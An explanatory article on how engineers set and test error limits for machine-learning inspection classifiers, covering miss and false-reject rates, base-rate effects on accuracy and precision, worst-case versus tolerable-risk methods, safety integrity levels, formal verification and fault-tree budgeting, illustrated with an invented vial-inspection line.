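# Setting and testing error limits for machine learning classifiers in quality control and safety-critical systems

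## What an inspection classifier does, and why accuracy does not describe its risk

An inspection classifier is a computer program that uses an image, a sound or some other signal from an object to assign it to one of two classes, usually "defective" or "good". Manufacturers use these programs to check medicine vials, circuit boards and food as they come off the line, and engineers use them to look for cracks in steel bridges and damage on power lines. In a machine learning classifier, a training procedure uses examples to derive the rule that separates the two classes. The resulting rule passes some defective objects and flags some good ones. Setting an error limit means deciding how often each error may happen, and testing the limit means establishing, from a finite number of trials, that the classifier stays within it.

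Setting and testing error limits both depend on the choice of measure. Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the share of all verdicts that are correct. When defects are rare, accuracy depends very little on how many of them the classifier misses.

### From image to verdict

Manufacturers of injectable medicines, for example, look for cracks in vials and their seals, by eye or with cameras, because a crack can let bacteria in. Conventional camera systems apply rules that engineers write by hand, and they raise many false alarms. In Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), Jorge Delgado, a scientific director at the drug company Amgen, cites estimates that such systems reject up to 20% of acceptable product, and sometimes more. They do so because the software mistakes glare for a crack in the glass, or bubbles for particles.

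In Delgado's account, staff building a learned model first collect sound and defective samples, photograph them under production conditions and label each image. A defective vial looks good in any picture that does not show the defect, which makes labelling harder. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* (Veillon, Shabushnig and colleagues, 2023) recommends freezing the model at this point, so that the manufacturer validates the same model that runs on the line. The group that wrote the paper includes staff of GSK, Novo Nordisk, Genentech and Amgen.

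The frozen model outputs a numerical score, and comparing that score with a decision threshold gives the verdict. For example, the detector in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) gives each photograph a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a photograph that scores above the threshold counts as a detected crack.

Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, describe a machine that inspects strips of five plastic vials. Defective strips are scarce, so they trained the machine's neural network only on good ones, using about 2.8 million small image patches. The network compresses each patch and then rebuilds it, and it tends to rebuild a scratch or a stuck particle badly because the training images contained only good vials. The score measures how much the rebuilt patch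 differs from the original, and is close to 0 for a clean patch and higher for an unusual one. The machine takes three pictures of each strip and cuts each picture into 20 patches, which gives 60 scores per strip. Each region of the vial has its own threshold, between about 0.013 and 0.046 in the final configuration, which Ferrari and colleagues tuned on separate data containing both good and defective samples. The machine rejects the whole strip if even one patch exceeds its threshold, and the entire process has to finish within half a second.

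The factory has to choose the threshold separately from the score. A lower threshold catches more defects but rejects more good product, and a higher one does the reverse. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compares 14 detectors and includes only methods that output scores instead of bare labels, because a factory can then accept more of whichever error does it less harm.

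### Four outcomes and five measures

Take an invented production line that fills one million vials a year. One vial in 1,000 has a cracked seal, which makes 1,000 cracked vials and 999,000 good ones. A classifier inspects them all. It misses 1% of the cracked vials and rejects 1% of the good ones, so every vial ends up in one of four groups:

| | Classifier rejects | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
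| Cracked seal | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Good seal | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The 10 cracked vials that pass are escapes, which are defective items that go on to the next stage or the customer. Five measures can be calculated from the table.

- The defect rate is the share of vials that are defective before inspection, here 1,000 in 1,000,000 or 0.1%. Statisticians call it the prevalence or base rate.
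- The miss rate is the share of truly defective vials that the classifier passes: 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Machine-learning papers more often give its complement, called recall or sensitivity, which is 99% here.
- The false reject rate is the share of good vials that the classifier flags: 9,990 in 999,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of rejected vials that are truly defective: 990 in 10,980, or about 9%.
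- Accuracy is the share of all vials that the classifier judges correctly: 990 plus 989,010 in 1,000,000, or 99.0%.

The names for these errors vary by field. In *Performance Assessment of Near-Perfect Machines*, an early note on testing inspection machines, Haralick (1989) used "misdetection rate" and "false alarm rate", and kept "rejection" for cases in which the machine declines to judge. Electronics manufacturers speak of slips and false calls. Readers need to know the denominator to interpret any of these figures. It is the number of defective items for the miss rate, the number of good items for the false reject rate, and the number of items in the reject bin for precision.

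This classifier has low precision even though it is right about 99% of cracked vials and about 99% of good ones. Roughly ten out of every eleven vials it rejects are good, because good vials outnumber cracked ones by 999 to 1, and 1% of the good vials is far more than 99% of the cracked ones.

### How the mix of cases moves accuracy

A machine that passed every vial without inspecting it would classify all 999,000 good vials correctly and all 1,000 cracked ones incorrectly. Its accuracy would be 99.9%, higher than the real classifier's 99.0%, but it would let through a hundred times as many cracked vials.

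Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give the formula behind this. Write d for the defect rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false reject rate. Then

accuracy = d × (1 − m) + (1 − d) × (1 − f).

Accuracy is thus an average of the classifier's success on defective items and its success on good ones, and each part counts in proportion to how common those items are. On the vial line d is 0.001, so success on cracked vials carries one thousandth of the weight. Four machines on the same line show the effect:

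| Miss rate | False reject rate | Accuracy | Escapes a year | Good vials rejected a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (passes everything) | 0% | 99.90% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 99.45% | 500 | 4,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 99.00% | 10 | 9,990 |
| 20% | 1% | 98.98% | 200 | 9,990 |

The last two machines in the table differ by a factor of twenty in escapes but by only 0.02 percentage points in accuracy. The machine that inspects nothing has the highest accuracy in the table, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick it.

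*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) studies the inspection of solder joints on circuit boards, where an optical system flags suspect boards for a human to check. Most flagged boards turn out to be fine, so a learned model can reduce the manual checks by clearing false alarms first. Pfab and Rothering trained five such models and added a dummy that always predicts "false alarm". The dummy was 99.2% accurate, better than four of the five trained models, but it would have let every defective board through. Pfab and Rothering therefore set a requirement for each type of error. The model may let through at most 1% of the defective boards, and it must remove at least 40% of the needless manual checks.

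Researchers know the weakness of accuracy, and many report other summary figures for rare classes. A popular one is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Pfab and Rothering point out that a model can reach an F1 score of 0.995 and still fail their requirement. For example, a model with perfect precision that lets through slightly more than 1% of the defects has a recall just under 0.99 and an F1 score of about 0.995.

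Balanced accuracy, another common choice, is the plain average of the success rates on the two classes, so it does not depend on the defect rate. But two models with the same balanced accuracy can have opposite faults, as *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that assess power-line defects in drone images, shows algebraically. On the vial line, a balanced accuracy of 90% could mean a 20% miss rate and no false rejects, which results in 200 escapes a year. It could also mean no misses and a 20% false reject rate, which results in 199,800 good vials being discarded each year. The power-line study found the same split among the real models it compared. Some mainly missed defects, others mainly reported defects that were not there, and a third kind mostly abstained. Balanced accuracy remains useful for ranking research models on a common scale. *Automated binary classification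 of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) used it to set thresholds for that purpose and warned that factories should not treat those thresholds as operating points.

### Precision travels badly

Precision depends on the defect rate even more strongly than accuracy does. If the vial classifier's two error rates stay at 1%, its precision is 99% when half of all vials are cracked, 50% when 1 in 100 is cracked, 9% at 1 in 1,000, and 1% at 1 in 10,000. Baygin and colleagues found the same pattern for a weaker classifier, with 80% recall and a 10% false reject rate. Its precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008 as the defect rate fell from one half to 1 in 1,000. Half of the 22 measures they catalogued change with the defect rate, but the miss rate and the false reject rate are among those that do not.

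*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for one detector on three pools of data, in which the share of true cases was 100%, 82% and 10.5%. The detector's precision was 1.00 on the first pool, 0.91 on the second and 0.183 on the third. Using the average of the first two to predict the third would have given about 0.955. A calculation from the error rates and the third pool's share of true cases gave 0.177.

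The same mistake is easy to make with test sets for inspection machines, since they nearly always contain far more defects than production does. Ferrari and colleagues tested their machine on a kit of 141 defective and 120 good products and reported an accuracy of 96.4%. The machine correctly classified 96.8% of one class and 96.0% of the other, and the reported accuracy fits best if the higher figure is for the defective products. About 97% of the products it rejected from the kit were real defects. If the same machine inspected products with one defect per 1,000, only about 2.4% of rejects would be real defects, because only the two error rates carry over from the kit to the production line. The kit was meant for comparing the machine with human inspectors on identical samples, and one with a defect per thousand products would have been useless for that.

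Even these error rates carry over from the test kit to the production line only if the items themselves are similar. The numbers of good and defective items can differ, but if the cracks on the line are finer than those in the kit, the miss rate will be higher.

### What a statement of risk needs

The number of escapes in a year is the number of items inspected, times the defect rate, times the miss rate. For the vial line that is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 10. If output doubles, there are 20 escapes. If a bad batch of seals raises the defect rate to 1 in 100 at the original output, there are 100. The classifier's accuracy is 99.0% in all three cases because its two error rates are equal. The miss rate alone does not describe the risk either, because the number of escapes also depends on how many defective items the classifier inspects.

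The last factor is the harm each escape does, which testing the classifier cannot measure. Wheat and colleagues contrast a food test that misses dangerous bacteria, which may put a consumer in hospital, with a check that misses a bubble in the paint. The same miss rate could be intolerable in the first case and unremarkable in the second. False rejects also do harm by wasting product, stopping lines and making operators lose trust in the alarm. How much they matter depends on what happens after the classifier flags an item. In bridge inspection, a person can look at the flagged photograph and dismiss it, so a false alarm takes up a few minutes, while a missed crack may endanger the bridge. On a vial line where nobody rechecks the rejects, each false reject destroys a good vial.

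Regulators have begun to write these distinctions down. *Annex 22*, draft rules for AI in medicine manufacturing from PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, lists accuracy as only one of several possible test measures, alongside sensitivity, specificity (one minus the false reject rate) and precision. It calls for an expert in the process to approve acceptance criteria before testing begins, and the criteria may not let the model do worse than the procedure it takes over from. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on the draft in 2025. It drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

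Setting and testing an error limit starts with the tolerable risk, which is how often harm of a given severity may occur. For the vial line, this is the number of cracked vials that may reach patients each year. Engineers use it to derive limits on the miss rate and the false reject rate. They set the decision threshold to meet both limits, if any threshold can, and then run an acceptance test on fresh cases with a pass rule fixed beforehand. If the classifier falls short, or if no affordable test could show that it is good enough, they add safeguards such as a second inspection. They keep monitoring the system in use because a new seal supplier or an ageing lamp can change the error rates even when the model stays the same.

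## Two ways engineers set safety requirements: the worst case and the tolerable risk

Long before they had classifiers, engineers developed two methods for deciding how much danger to accept. In worst-case dimensioning, they size a system for the most severe conditions it must withstand, rather than for typical ones. In the risk-based method, they state how often harm of a given severity may occur and design the system to stay below that frequency. The risk-based method applies fairly well to learned classifiers, as long as engineers keep track of the units. Worst-case dimensioning applies only in part, because there is no single measure of what makes one photograph worse than another.

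### Sizing for the worst load

Designers of aircraft structures first work out the limit load. The helicopter rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, define this as the largest load expected in service. Designers then multiply it by a factor of safety to get the ultimate load. The factor is 1.5 for large aeroplanes in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) and for small aeroplanes in the current eCFR. If the largest load expected on a wing is 100 tonnes, the wing must hold 150 tonnes. It may flex at the limit load but must spring back, and it must hold the ultimate load for at least three seconds.

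The extra half covers whatever the calculation left out, such as a weak batch of metal or an unusually strong gust. Where designers know less, they need a larger reserve. The small-aeroplane rules in the eCFR require a special factor for any part that has an uncertain design value or that varies because of uncertainties in manufacturing or inspection methods, so an unreliable inspection can make an aircraft heavier.

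Manufacturers face a milder version of the problem when parts must fit together. Suppose four metal plates, each 10 mm thick with a tolerance of ±0.1 mm, must slide into one slot. A worst-case calculation assumes all four are as thick as the tolerance allows, so the slot must be 4 × 10.1 = 40.4 mm wide. Every stack of acceptable plates will then fit, but a typical stack will be loose.

A statistical calculation takes into account that four plates are rarely all at the limit together. It assumes that the thicknesses vary independently around 10 mm in a bell curve, and that 0.1 mm is three standard deviations. Independent standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so three standard deviations of the whole stack are 0.1 × √4 = 0.2 mm. A 40.2 mm slot halves the slack, but about 1 stack in 740 will be too thick for it.

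The 40.2 mm slot relies on plate thicknesses varying independently around the right average. If a worn tool adds 0.05 mm to every plate, 93% of the plates are still within tolerance, but half of the stacks no longer fit that slot. The 40.4 mm slot still fits any stack of plates that are within tolerance.

Nuclear engineers design for accidents in a similar way. A design-basis accident is one that a plant must survive without a dangerous release of radioactive material. For a water-cooled reactor, the classic case is a clean break of the largest cooling pipe. The designers also assume that the plant loses outside power and that one safety component fails. Even then, US rules require the emergency cooling to keep the metal around the fuel below about 1,200°C. This approach protects a plant only against events no more severe than those its designers considered. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan,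 the operator had assessed the site for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the wave in March 2011 was more than twice as high.

Nobody can name the largest possible flood, so engineers choose a return period. The 100-year flood is the water level that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year, and US flood maps use it to mark hazard areas. After the flood of 1953, the Netherlands chose a 10,000-year level for the sea defences of its most populous region.

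In all these cases the designer knows what the load is, whether a force, a thickness or a height of water, and whether more or less of it is worse. A wing that holds 150 tonnes will hold 120 applied in the same way, so one test at the highest load covers the lower ones. Extra metal or a higher dike gives a margin against any load of that kind.

### Stating a tolerable risk

The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines the terms of the risk-based method. Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below that level.

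The accepted level of risk varies widely. The committee notes that the same aircraft has one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military use. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) contrasts the tens of deaths a year that the public accepts in commercial aviation with the hundreds of thousands it accepts on the roads. No calculation produces these levels, but regulators have procedures for arguing about them.

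British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds rough limits. It considers a yearly risk of death intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

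On the invented vial line, 10 cracked vials escape each year. Suppose a second camera would stop nine of them, 1 escape in 100 causes a serious infection, and the company values preventing one infection at £2 million. The camera would then prevent 0.09 infections a year, a benefit worth £180,000. If it costs £300,000 a year, it is not worth buying on an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. Under the British test, the company would probably still have to buy it, because a cost of 1.7 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate, though the law fixes no ratio.

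French railways use a different criterion, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The draft European rules for AI in medicine manufacturing apply the same idea to acceptance criteria. If human inspectors on the vial line missed 5% of cracked seals, a classifier that misses 1% would pass. The comparison is only possible if somebody has measured the inspectors' miss rate. Because the criterion covers overall safety, a new system can be worse than the old one at detecting some types of crack if it does enough better on others.

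Once a risk level exists, engineers have to pass it on to the parts of the system. The international standard IEC 61508 does this for electronic safety functions with four safety integrity levels (SILs). The National Academies committee gives traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. The numerical bands depend on how often the function has to act:

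| Level | Chance of failure on each demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The hourly column applies to the vial classifier because the classifier receives 1,000 cracked vials a year. A miss rate of 1% lets ten of them through, or about 10⁻³ per hour, which is about a hundred times the limit for SIL 1. To reach SIL 1, the classifier could miss no more than about 1 cracked vial in 11,000. Reading the 1% as a failure chance of 10⁻² on each demand would wrongly place the classifier at the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

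Learned models fit neither the standard's hardware requirements nor its software requirements well. The standard applies its numerical bands to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. For software, it prescribes development methods that become stricter with each level, because a programming fault produces the same wrong result every time the same input occurs. A frozen classifier's errors are also repeatable, since the same image always gets the same score, but they look random only because the images vary.

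### Aviation's inverse scale

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, relates severity to probability directly. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
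| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

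A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulates 75 million hours. At the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, one type of catastrophic failure would occur 0.075 times on average over the fleet's life, so probably never. If the aircraft had 100 such failure types, all at the limit, the fleet would suffer seven or eight failures. The FAA keeps these figures because the record in service has been acceptable, and it does not treat them as goals for the accident rate. It also warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

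### How the two methods mix

A return period expresses a probability. A house built at the 100-year flood level has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of flooding at least once in 30 years. A Dutch dike built to the 10,000-year level has about a 1% chance of being overtopped in a century. The Netherlands chose the rarer flood because more people and property lie behind the dike, so its "worst case" already combines severity and frequency. Engineers extrapolate the 10,000-year level from much shorter tide records.

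The largest load that an aircraft designer expects in service also has a probability. FAA guidance lets analysts assign a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour to the strongest gust in the design rules. At that rate, an airline that flies a million hours a year should meet such a gust about ten times a year.

The FAA's risk-based guidance also contains worst-case rules. Designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Analysts assign ordinary icing a probability of 1, as if ice were always present. The FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from the probability rule because evacuations vary too much to calculate meaningful odds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

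In practice, engineers use probabilities when they have good grounds for them, and otherwise choose a specific condition and design for it.

### Four meanings of "worst case" for a classifier

A factory manager who wants a classifier to be safe "in the worst case" could mean four different things.

One way to set a safety requirement is to start from the worst consequence of an error. On the vial line, this is a patient dying of an infection from a cracked vial. Engineers can identify it before they train a classifier, by tracing what could happen to a patient if a cracked vial passes inspection. They then use it to assign the error to a severity class. This part of the traditional method needs no change for machine learning.

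The manager could also mean the worst input, which is the image most likely to fool the classifier out of all those the camera might take. This meaning is the most like the heaviest load on a wing, but it is also the hardest to use.

A third possibility is the worst subgroup. A subgroup is a defined part of the inputs whose errors are counted separately. Suppose 900 of the year's 1,000 cracked vials have wide cracks and 100 have hairline cracks, and the classifier misses one wide crack and nine hairline ones. The overall miss rate is 1%, but the rate for hairline cracks is 9%. Such gaps are common because learning methods favour frequent cases and make more mistakes on rare ones, as the National Academies committee points out. Engineers can measure the error rate of the worst subgroup if they have named that subgroup in advance and collected enough examples of it.

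Finally, the worst case can be the highest error rate compatible with the test data. If a classifier misses none of 100 cracked vials in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 30 cracked vials a year would escape detection. Engineers can calculate this limit directly from the test results, and more testing lowers it.

A safety margin works well for error rates but badly for inputs. A factory that can tolerate a miss rate of 1% can require 0.5%, much as a wing designer designs for 50% more than the maximum expected load.

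### Why nobody can design for the worst input

Image conditions cannot be ranked from mild to severe the way loads on a beam can, where heavier is worse. A crack can disappear in a dark picture and also in an overexposed one. Glare may hide it at one camera angle and reveal it at another, and a water droplet may do either. Engineers therefore learn little about performance in the brightest light from a test in the dimmest, and little about combinations of conditions from testing each one alone. Flaw size comes closest to a usable scale, and engineers have built a separate testing method around it.

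It is also hard to say which images a training set covers. The National Academies committee explains that images consist of so many numbers that every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. An engineer therefore cannot draw a boundary around the training images and trust the model inside it, as one might with temperature and pressure data.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, are the clearest evidence that inputs a classifier gets wrong can be close to ones it gets right. The committee reproduces a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, labelled correctly. After a change too small for people to see, the network labelled it an ostrich.

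A classifier simpler than a real network shows why random trials can miss a failure that a deliberate search finds at once. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of equal size but different signs. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of it cancels and its typical effect grows only with √n. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel in the harmful direction, so the effect grows with n. For a standard colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the attack's effect is almost 400 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

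Defences have improved but have not solved the problem. When the National Academies report appeared, the best models on RobustBench, a public test of resistance to such attacks, still had accuracy not much above 70% under attack.

How much adversarial examples matter depends on the setting. On a vial line, nobody is trying to deceive the camera, and chance will almost never alter every pixel in the direction that pushes the classifier toward the wrong answer. The line's miss rate can therefore be low even though adversarial examples exist. But a low miss rate, even one measured on a great many vials, does not imply that the worst input is harmless.

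### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification is the most direct attempt to deal with the worst input. A test checks one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover every input in a region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Take an image x₀ that belongs to class c, and a small number ε. The classifier is robust at x₀ if

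f(x) = c for every image x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε.

A typical verifier calculates, layer by layer, upper and lower limits on the network's outputs for images in this region. If the lower limit on the correct class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score, the property holds. If the limits are too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

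Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for six networks whose training was designed to make them provably robust. Researchers checked each one on 10,000 test images and allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 is a set of photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. The table shows the narrower network of each pair:

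| Test images and largest change to each pixel value | Correct on the original image | Proved correct for every permitted change | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A change of 2/255 is two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. Yet in the first row, about 11% of the images are ones that the network classified correctly but that some permitted change would turn into errors. Protection against larger changes reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, to only 57% for the network trained to withstand eight steps. Across all six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, and these timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

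Each of these proofs gives a worst-case result, but only for the neighbourhood of one test image. The 66% figure is the share of test images for which a worst-case property holds. Like an ordinary error rate, it applies to new images only if they resemble the test set.

The regions are also small in physical terms. One benchmark in the competition verifies an indoor object classifier against camera movements of about 0.01 mm, or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A camera beside a filling machine probably vibrates by more than that. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) studies how changes of viewpoint distort images. It includes a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, whose images had to be shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels to suit current verification methods. If a seal 20 mm wide filled such an image, each pixel would cover about 0.6 mm, and a crack 0.05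 mm wide would span about a twelfth of a pixel's width.

Verification can be possible even for large networks. The competition includes one with 138 million parameters, though some of its tasks change only a single pixel of the input. Changes in weather or lighting are hard to define as a region of inputs, and the National Academies committee notes that a set of simple pixel changes often cannot represent them. One alternative is to train a second network to generate realistic variations, then verify the classifier over everything it can produce. The competition has a benchmark of this kind that varies the slant of handwritten digits. How well such a proof applies in practice depends on how well the generator covers real variations.

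Verification is closest to traditional engineering when the inputs are few and have physical meaning. Another benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so a proof over a range of those inputs covers flight situations that an engineer can identify.

The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported result from the winning program, which settled 3,164 tasks, and 94 from the fourth-place program. A factory that relied on a proof would have to check the verifier as well as the classifier.

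### Average loss and unknown conditions

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, argues that the standard aim of machine learning leaves out part of what engineers mean by safety. Training searches for the rule h with the smallest average loss over m examples:

average loss = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is a number that measures how wrong the output is. With enough training examples from the same source as future cases, a low average L in training leads to a low average L in use. In Varshney's terms, this approach deals with risk, where the possible outcomes have known probabilities. Safety also requires engineers to reduce uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, because serious harm often occurs under rare or unexpected conditions.

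Varshney gives several reasons why the average is not enough. The training examples may come from a different source than the cases in use, and there may be no way to tell. The training set may contain no examples of some rare kinds of input, so the model's output on them reflects its built-in assumptions instead of evidence. A system may also make so few decisions that its results differ widely from the long-run average. Even on the vial line, which averages 10 escapes a year, the count would range from 4 to 17 in nearly all years through chance alone. Finally, the usual loss measures prediction error without accounting for who gets hurt.

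Varshney accepts the distance between an image's score and the decision threshold as a classifier's safety margin, but only where training examples are plentiful. Where they are sparse, the threshold's position depends largely on the model's assumptions, so a score far from it is not evidence of safety. He recommends that a person examine every case with a rare combination of features, whatever its score.

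His own counterpart to a safety factor is to choose the model that does best under the least favourable assumption about unknown conditions. On the vial line, let the unknown be the share of hairline cracks, which is normally 10% but could reach 100% with a new seal supplier. Model A is the classifier described above, with its weakness for hairline cracks. Model B misses 2% of wide cracks and 3% of hairline ones. With 1,000 cracked vials a year, the escapes are:

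| | 10% hairline cracks | 100% hairline cracks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 90 |
| Model B | 21 | 30 |

Model A is better for the normal mix of cracks. Varshney's method compares each model with the best available one in each situation. At its worst, A lets through 3 times as many cracked vials as the better model, and B only 2.1 times as many, so the method selects B. As a result, 11 more cracked vials get through in every normal year. This is worst-case dimensioning again, with the share of hairline cracks as the load. As in flood engineering, somebody has to think of the right hazard, so the method doesn't protect against a kind of crack that nobody has imagined.

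The National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion nine years later. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, as saying that machine learning has generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. The committee's chair, George Pappas, contrasted the 95% or 97% accuracy that satisfies machine-learning researchers with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety-critical systems require.

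The contrast fairly describes two professional cultures, but the numbers have different units. The 95% is the share of images labelled correctly, while aviation's 10⁻⁹ is a rate per flight hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 5% error rate means 1,800 wrong labels an hour. Most of these may do no harm, because the next image corrects them or the mislabelled object does not matter. The gap is large, but its size depends on how many decisions the system makes in an hour and how many of its errors lead to an accident.

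One reply to the argument against averages is that it would also apply to aviation's safety targets, which are averages too. The FAA defines the probability of a failure per flight hour as the number of times the failure is expected to occur over the whole life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft fly.

I think the reply succeeds against the simple version of the argument.

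An average can serve as a safety target if it counts harmful events, covers the real exposure and uses defensible probabilities. The average training loss usually doesn't count harmful events, and a test-set error rate may not cover the real exposure.

If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA also requires analysts to calculate the risk for that phase instead of averaging it over the whole flight. A factory could apply the same rule. Ten escapes give the same yearly miss rate whether they are spread over the year or all in one batch sent to one hospital, but the single batch puts far more risk on one group of patients. The FAA's rule about single failures applies whatever the average risk is, so an aircraft's safety does not depend on one component's estimated reliability.

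Varshney's point about unknown conditions still holds despite the reply, because an average doesn't cover conditions that nobody sampled. Safety engineers usually respond by reducing the number of these conditions. According to Frueh, Pappas describes this as a difference in design philosophy, in which safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a certain level of safety, while machine-learning researchers want a model that works in every environment. The restricted domain is the operational domain, the stated range of conditions in which the classifier is meant to work.

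The worst-case approach suits a vial inspection line better than a public road because engineers can control the conditions on the line. They can enclose the camera, fix the lamp and hold each vial at the same angle. They can also measure the brightness of every image and stop the line when brightness leaves the tested range. This lets them test at both ends of the range and add a margin, as they would for the thickness of a plate, but they cannot set such limits on the shapes of cracks in the vials.

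## Turning a system safety target into a limit on the classifier's errors

A company that has decided how many infections from cracked vials it will tolerate does not yet know what miss rate to demand of its classifier. To find out, its engineers trace the steps from a missed crack to an infected patient and estimate how often each step happens. In the simplest case there is only one path to harm, and the frequencies multiply:

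harmful events per year = E × m × u × h

E is the exposure, which is the number of dangerous cases the classifier meets in a year, and m is its miss rate. The factor u is the chance that nothing else prevents the harm after a miss, and h is the chance that harm then follows. If T is the tolerable number of harmful events per year, the limit on the miss rate is

m ≤ T / (E × u × h).

The vial line produces 1,000 cracked vials a year, so E is 1,000. The example of the second camera assumed that 1 escape in 100 causes a serious infection. To split this figure into u and h, suppose nurses notice and discard four out of five escaped vials, so u is 0.2, and 1 in 20 of the cracked vials that patients do receive causes an infection, so h is 0.05. The present classifier's miss rate of 1% then leads to 0.1 infections a year, or one every ten years. If the company tolerates only one every 50 years,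 T is 0.02, and the miss rate may be at most 0.02 / (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.2%, a fifth of the present rate.

The factory can estimate E from its own records, but u depends on nurses it never observes. If they caught only half of the cracked vials, the limit would drop to 0.08%. u also has to apply to the cracks the classifier misses, which may differ from cracks in general. Nine of the ten cracks the present classifier misses each year are hairline cracks, and nurses probably overlook many of those too. If the factory measured u on wide cracks, it would set the limit too high.

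E and m must also refer to the same kind of item, which on the vial line is a vial. A camera on a moving vehicle takes many pictures of the same object, so its miss rate per picture can be very different from its miss rate per object.

### Dividing the target with a fault tree

Most systems can cause the same harm in several ways. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the harmful event and branches down to its possible causes. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough, and the probabilities of rare causes approximately add up. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Engineers start with the tolerable probability of the harmful event and give each cause a share of it. The share given to a component's failure is that component's error budget.

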